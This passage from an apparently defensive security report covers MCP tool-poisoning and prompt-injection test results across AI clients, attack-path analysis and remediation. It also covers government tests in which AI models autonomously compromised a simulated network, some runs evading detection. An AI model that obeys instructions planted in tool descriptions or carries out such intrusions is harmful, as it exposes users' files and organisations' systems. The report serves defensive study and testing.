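| Attack | Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5 | OpenAI with GPT-4.1 | Cursor 2.3.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool with a deceptive name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
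| Server with a deceptive name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rug pull | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Tool shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |

With only 15 attempts, even a 100% result is consistent with a true rate of about 80%. The researchers also tested two added defences, which on average stopped 17.9% and 28.9% of the attacks they covered.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven clients in November 2025. The four poisoned tools used in the tests tried to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet.

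| Client | Blocked | Partly successful | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue 1.2.10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline 3.34.0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow 1.7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Claude Desktop did well in this test but failed against every tool poisoning attempt in Yang's. The two teams used different models and different poisoned text, and Huang's team attributes much of the protection to model refusals rather than client checks. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions.

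Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the model. Their test cannot establish this, because Cursor used its default models while most of the other clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor's poor result may be partly due to its models.

Newer versions may behave differently. Neither table covers the appliance company's assistant, because it is its own host. The company can connect a test server whose tool description contains an instruction for the model to add a harmless code word to every call, then count how often the word appears. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

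### Whether risk climbs with each added server

Pynt (2025), which sells API security, claimed in July 2025 that a single MCP server carries a 9% risk of exploitation. VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* reports that Pynt put the risk at over 50% for three servers and 92% for ten.

Pynt's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* describes the data behind these figures. The company took 281 popular server setups from public documentation and open-source projects. It counted a server as high-risk if it both offered a sensitive capability, such as running code, and processed input from untrusted sources, such as web pages. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, Golan Yosef, who wrote the Pynt study, did not disclose how he calculated the increase with the number of servers.

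If each server independently carried a 9% risk, the totals would be much lower:

three servers: 1 − 0.91^3 ≈ 25%

ten servers: 1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 61%

Pynt's curve must therefore include some extra risk from combining servers. That is reasonable in principle, because one server can bring in hostile text and another can act on it. Yosef demonstrated this with a web page that was fetched through one server and led another to run commands. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 3 with three servers to 45 with ten. But without the formula, nobody can check the 92% figure.

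The percentages are also based on the servers' traits, not on counts of real attacks, so they don't measure the chance that an attack will happen. VentureBeat's "92% probability of exploitation" doesn't specify a time period or a type of attacker. The appliance company will learn more from its existing lists of outsiders' text, sensitive sources and outward channels. A fourth server that only converts currencies would add little risk if it passed vetting, but one that reads web pages would expose every other tool to outsiders' text.

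### Whether to fix the protocol or the software around it

OX published a broader set of findings on April 15, 2026, according to MCP.Directory's *MCP Security 2026* (2026). One problem is that a host runs whatever command its configuration file gives for starting a local server, so anyone who can change the file can run a program of their choice on that machine. VentureBeat reports that hostile web content could change the file through several AI code editors, and that in one of them, Windsurf, the attack needed no user action.

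VentureBeat's headline gives 200,000 servers with this flaw, but that is OX's upper estimate. OX counted just over 7,000 exposed servers.

Anthropic calls the behaviour a feature, according to VentureBeat. There is a good argument for that view, since the setting exists to start programs and a protocol cannot determine which programs a company trusts. On this view, the fault lies with an editor that lets a web page change its configuration. However, OX found more than 200 affected open-source projects, which supports a central fix. If so many developers made the same mistake, a safer default in the software they all build on would protect more users than 200 separate repairs.

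The two positions are compatible, because starting programs can remain a feature while the shared software blocks, by default, any command the owner has not approved.

It is clearer who should fix the other problems in this section. Only a server's developers can make its tools check their input, and Ananto's team argues that they should do so even when the input comes from a trusted model. Fixing silent drift requires a change to the registry, because no single developer can add the missing record of tool definitions. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep a version history of tools and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to another host. Clients can start pinning without waiting for either change.

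Until the defaults improve, the appliance company should treat its MCP configuration as program code. Only a few engineers should be able to edit it, a second person should review each change, and the host should start only commands on a short approved list.

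## Ranking the findings, fixing them and checking the fixes

The appliance company's scans and tests have produced about 300 findings, far more than its small security team can fix this month. Most tools sort findings by severity, which is rated for each fault by itself. A fault rated severe that an attacker can't use to reach anything valuable can therefore rank above three moderate ones that together let a stranger download every support ticket.

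### How moderate findings combine

Suppose the marketing team left a test copy of a workflow builder on a public address with no login. The machine it runs on uses a default service identity that can read every storage bucket in the account. The bucket of support tickets still contains some card numbers.

A tool might reasonably rate each of these as moderate, because the builder holds no customer data, outsiders cannot use the identity directly, and the bucket is private. But anyone who opens the builder can add Python code to a workflow, run it under the machine's identity and copy the tickets. The tool's top-ranked finding might be a critical flaw in an image library on a machine that accepts no outside connections and holds only made-up data.

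The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a longer chain in its own cloud platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the platform, which held no real data. The AI models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model combined five steps to reach other users' work, for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the path afterwards, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

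### Building a path graph

A path graph represents machines, identities and data stores as points, with one-way links showing how an intruder could move between them. Network rules and outside tests show which machines a stranger can use. Permissions link each machine to the identity it runs under, and each identity to the data it can read. Data classification marks the points that need protecting. A program then searches forward from every entry point and lists the routes that reach marked data. For an agent, the graph also needs links to the agent's tools from text that outsiders can write.

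The appliance company's graph might contain two routes to the tickets, because a notebook that contractors log in to uses the same default identity:

internet → workflow builder → default identity → ticket bucket

stolen contractor password → notebook → default identity → ticket bucket

| Fix | Hours of work | Routes it breaks | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a login on the workflow builder | 1 | First | None |
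| Close the notebook to contractors | 4 | Second | Contractors need another way to work |
| Stop the default identity reading the ticket bucket | 2 | Both | None, if no program relies on it |
| Remove personal data from the tickets | 40 | Neither, but there is less to steal | The team has to recheck the training data |

Because there are two ways in, the best single fix is to remove the permission, which takes two hours, while closing both entrances takes five. The training job has its own identity, so it would keep working. Adding a login to the builder would be the quickest fix only if the builder were the sole way in. The team should still add the login soon after removing the permission, because a stranger could use the builder for other purposes.

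Standard algorithms can find the set of links that takes the least work to cut, even in a very large graph. They treat each fix as removing one link, but a change to a shared role may remove hundreds. It is often more practical to have a program try each fix in turn and count the remaining routes.

The graph includes only links that somebody has found. If a laptop with a saved key is missing from the inventory, every route through that laptop is missing from the graph.

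### How false alarms change the order

Kraishan checked the scanner's findings by hand and measured a precision of 0.79 for servers that pass on a caller's token and 0.17 for command injection. Suppose the appliance company has 40 findings of each kind and needs half an hour to check each one.

| | Passed-on tokens | Command injection |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 40 | 40 |
| Expected real ones | 40 × 0.79 ≈ 32 | 40 × 0.17 ≈ 7 |
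| Time to check them all | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Time per real finding | About 38 minutes | About 3 hours |

Checking the tokens first finds real faults more than four times as fast. Command injection should still come first if a real case would do more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a real token fault (0.79 / 0.17). That is plausible on a server that holds the payment account's key, since an intruder who can run commands there could take the key and everything else on the machine.

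The team can check part of either group first. If only six of the command injection findings are on servers that outsiders can reach, checking those six takes three hours and covers the most urgent cases. Some findings don't need checking. If restricting an unused server's address takes ten minutes and is easy to undo, the team should do it without spending half an hour confirming the finding.

Precision also varies between scanners and codebases, so the company should record how many of its own findings turn out to be real. Kraishan's precision of 0.17 is based on only 42 findings, so the expected number of real command injections among the 40 could plausibly be from 3 to 12.

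False alarms affect paths even more than single findings, because every link has to be real. If three links each come from a check with a precision of 0.79, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole path exists is

0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.49

If one of the three comes from the command injection check instead, the chance falls to about 0.11. The team should test the least certain link first, since disproving one link rules out the path.

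People still have to triage what AI reviewers report. In AISI's exercise, asking a model to review source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports. It also took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered. Many of the reports described faults that were less serious than the model had rated them or that nobody could exploit in practice. Letting models try attacks on the running system gave more conclusive results.

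### Repairing a fault in the right order

If the team also finds the payment account's key in a workflow on the open builder, it should first block outside access to the builder. But it should keep the machine and copy its logs, which may show who visited.

Next, the team should revoke the key before deleting it from the workflow. Deleting it first would leave the key working for anyone who had copied it, and might destroy the team's only record of which key was exposed. If nobody appears to be misusing the key, the team can create a replacement, move the refunds server to it and then revoke the old one. If a stranger is already using the key, the team should revoke it at once, even though refunds will stop for a while.

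The log search should start from the day the exposure began, which may be weeks before anyone noticed it. The team compares the addresses that used the key with those of the company's own machines. It also looks for accounts, keys or permissions created with the old key, because these keep working after the team revokes the old key. Finding nothing suspicious is reassuring only if logging was on for the whole period.

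An engineer then repeats the outside request that originally succeeded. The team should also test the next link in the chain by trying to read the ticket bucket with the default identity. Finally, they should confirm that the training job still runs, because if the fix has broken it, someone under pressure may restore the old permission.

To stop the fault returning, the company can add a rule that checks each configuration file before deployment. The rule might reject any AI server that accepts connections from every internet address, or any default identity with access to a bucket marked as sensitive. The team should test the rule by submitting a file that breaks it. Engineers can also change settings by hand, so the company should enforce the rule in the cloud account itself where the provider allows it. Each exception needs an owner and an expiry date that the owner cannot extend alone.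 In Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure, somebody had extended the token's expiry date by 30 years.

### Measuring the work

Many teams report their average time to fix a fault, counted from discovery. Suppose the workflow builder became public on November 3, a scan found it on November 24 and an engineer closed it the next day. The time to fix was one day, but strangers could use the builder for 22. A better measure is time exposed, which runs from the change that caused the fault until an outside test confirms the repair. Cloud logs can usually supply the date of that change. The company should report the longest exposure as well as the median, and include faults that are still open, because otherwise a bucket that stays public for a year won't affect the figures until somebody closes it.

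The share of assets with an owner is another useful measure, provided the team does not choose which assets are counted. A team could improve its score by leaving awkward systems out of the inventory. A reviewer can prevent this by picking systems from the cloud bill and network logs, then asking each named owner to confirm that the system is theirs. The share of repaired faults that return within 90 days shows whether the preventive rules work.

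The number of findings closed is easy to game. The appliance company could close 297 minor findings out of 300 and report 99% completion while the three that expose its tickets remain open. A team can also close findings by marking them as false positives, so someone else should recheck a sample of those.

### How fast and cheap attacks have become

How much exposure a company can tolerate depends on how quickly attackers find faults. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that lets AI models search for and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, but warned that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

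The best measurements of cost come from AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. In the task described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started on a machine connected to the network, but had no login for the network's Windows systems. It had to gain administrator control of the research division's systems without human help.

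| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a better guide to a typical attack.

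AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The simulated network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

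A mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access than AISI intended. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold. The test is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of how it gets in. In the appliance company's graph, the equivalent is an intruder who has already opened the workflow builder.

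Other limits of the test may cause it to understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much a model could achieve with a human expert directing it, and a real network has users to deceive and old systems to exploit.

The security firm Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on tests of evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both results can be right. Together, they suggest that strong settings and active monitoring still make an attack harder.

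The cost has probably fallen quickly. In April, Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert could complete an earlier AISI test more cheaply and reliably than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That test used a smaller, weakly defended network, so its costs are not directly comparable with those for Zero Energy.

Safeguards in commercial products help, but a company cannot rely on them. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed models by four to seven months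 in cyber skills. AISI cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and apply patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The appliance company should therefore run its outside tests at least daily and after every deployment. It can also use AI models as AISI did, on a copy of its systems with no customer data. AISI's exercise cost less than £1,000 in model fees and took two weeks of staff time.

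The company should check whether its monitoring detects these tests. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous activity in AISI's exercise, while a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to obtain credentials. According to Martin, the NCSC considers today's AI attack software easy to detect but warns that later versions may be harder to detect.

### Whether posture work reduces breaches

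IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million. It also reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that extensively used AI and automation in security than at those that used none. In its announcement, IBM (2026) turns this difference into a causal claim by saying that companies using these tools "cut breach costs".

The comparison alone cannot support that claim, because organisations that buy a lot of security automation may also have larger security teams, newer systems or better backups. IBM sponsored the study and sells security software. "AI and automation in security" is also much broader than posture management, so a vendor should not quote the $1.93 million as the return on an AI-SPM tool.

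A more basic limit is that the study cannot show whether posture work made a breach less likely. The Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach, and did not compare them with similar organisations that had avoided one.

The average cost of a breach could rise when posture work succeeds. Suppose a group of companies would normally suffer 30 small breaches costing $1 million each and 10 large ones costing $8 million each. Their losses would total $110 million, an average of $2.75 million per breach. If better settings prevented 20 of the small breaches, total losses would fall to $90 million but the average would rise to $4.5 million.

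IBM's figures on causes are more relevant. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems and compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins were among the most common causes, at 27% each. If these percentages refer to the organisations that reported such a breach, each represents only about 33 organisations. The figures suggest that ordinary faults around a model matter, but they do not show how often such faults lead to a breach, because IBM did not count organisations that had the same faults and were not breached.

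Martin similarly reports the NCSC's view that good security practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen in the recent AI-driven attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that AI models which reached real systems during security tests that summer mostly used basic means, such as exposed credentials. These cases give good reason to think that fixing such faults would have stopped particular attacks, but they do not show how many attackers would have found another way in.

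A better study would compare similar systems with and without a particular control. For example, a hosting provider could give a randomly chosen half of its new customers a safer default, then count exposures and break-ins in both groups. Researchers could run a weaker version of this test by comparing Supabase projects created before and after the company changed its default permissions. Until someone publishes such a study, the case for posture work rests mainly on the fact that strangers cannot use a permission that has been removed.

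### What standards and laws ask for

Two voluntary NIST frameworks cover this work. The AI Risk Management Framework divides it into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The more general Cybersecurity Framework calls for inventories of hardware, software, services and data, and for ranking the responses to each risk. Neither sets a deadline for closing a public storage bucket, so a company has to set its own.

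OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications lists risks such as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and agents with too many permissions, and gives ways to reduce each one. The list is useful for finding gaps in a testing plan, but it is not a certification scheme, so a supplier that claims to be "OWASP compliant" should explain which tests it ran.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its security duties depend on what a system does. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs and have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against attackers who tamper with training data or extract confidential information. A tool that a kettle retailer used to rank job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but its customer support assistant would not. The assistant would still have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. The Act set August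 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a company building a high-risk system needs to confirm which date applies.

For the support tickets, the EU's data protection law matters more. It requires security appropriate to the risk and regular testing of whether the measures work.

An auditor can verify some of this much more firmly than the rest.

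| Claim | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI system has an owner | Pick systems from the cloud bill and contact the owners | Systems that appear in no bill or log |
| The company closed an exposure | Repeat the original test from outside | Other routes to the same data |
| The logs record every tool call | Make a test call and look for it | Gaps before the audit |
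| A rule blocks public buckets | Submit a bad configuration file | Changes that bypass the rule |
| The assistant resists prompt injection | Rerun the company's tests and add new ones | Attacks that nobody has tried |

Whether security is "appropriate" remains a judgement. The auditor can examine why the company accepted a risk, who approved the decision and whether that person knew about the other faults on the same path.
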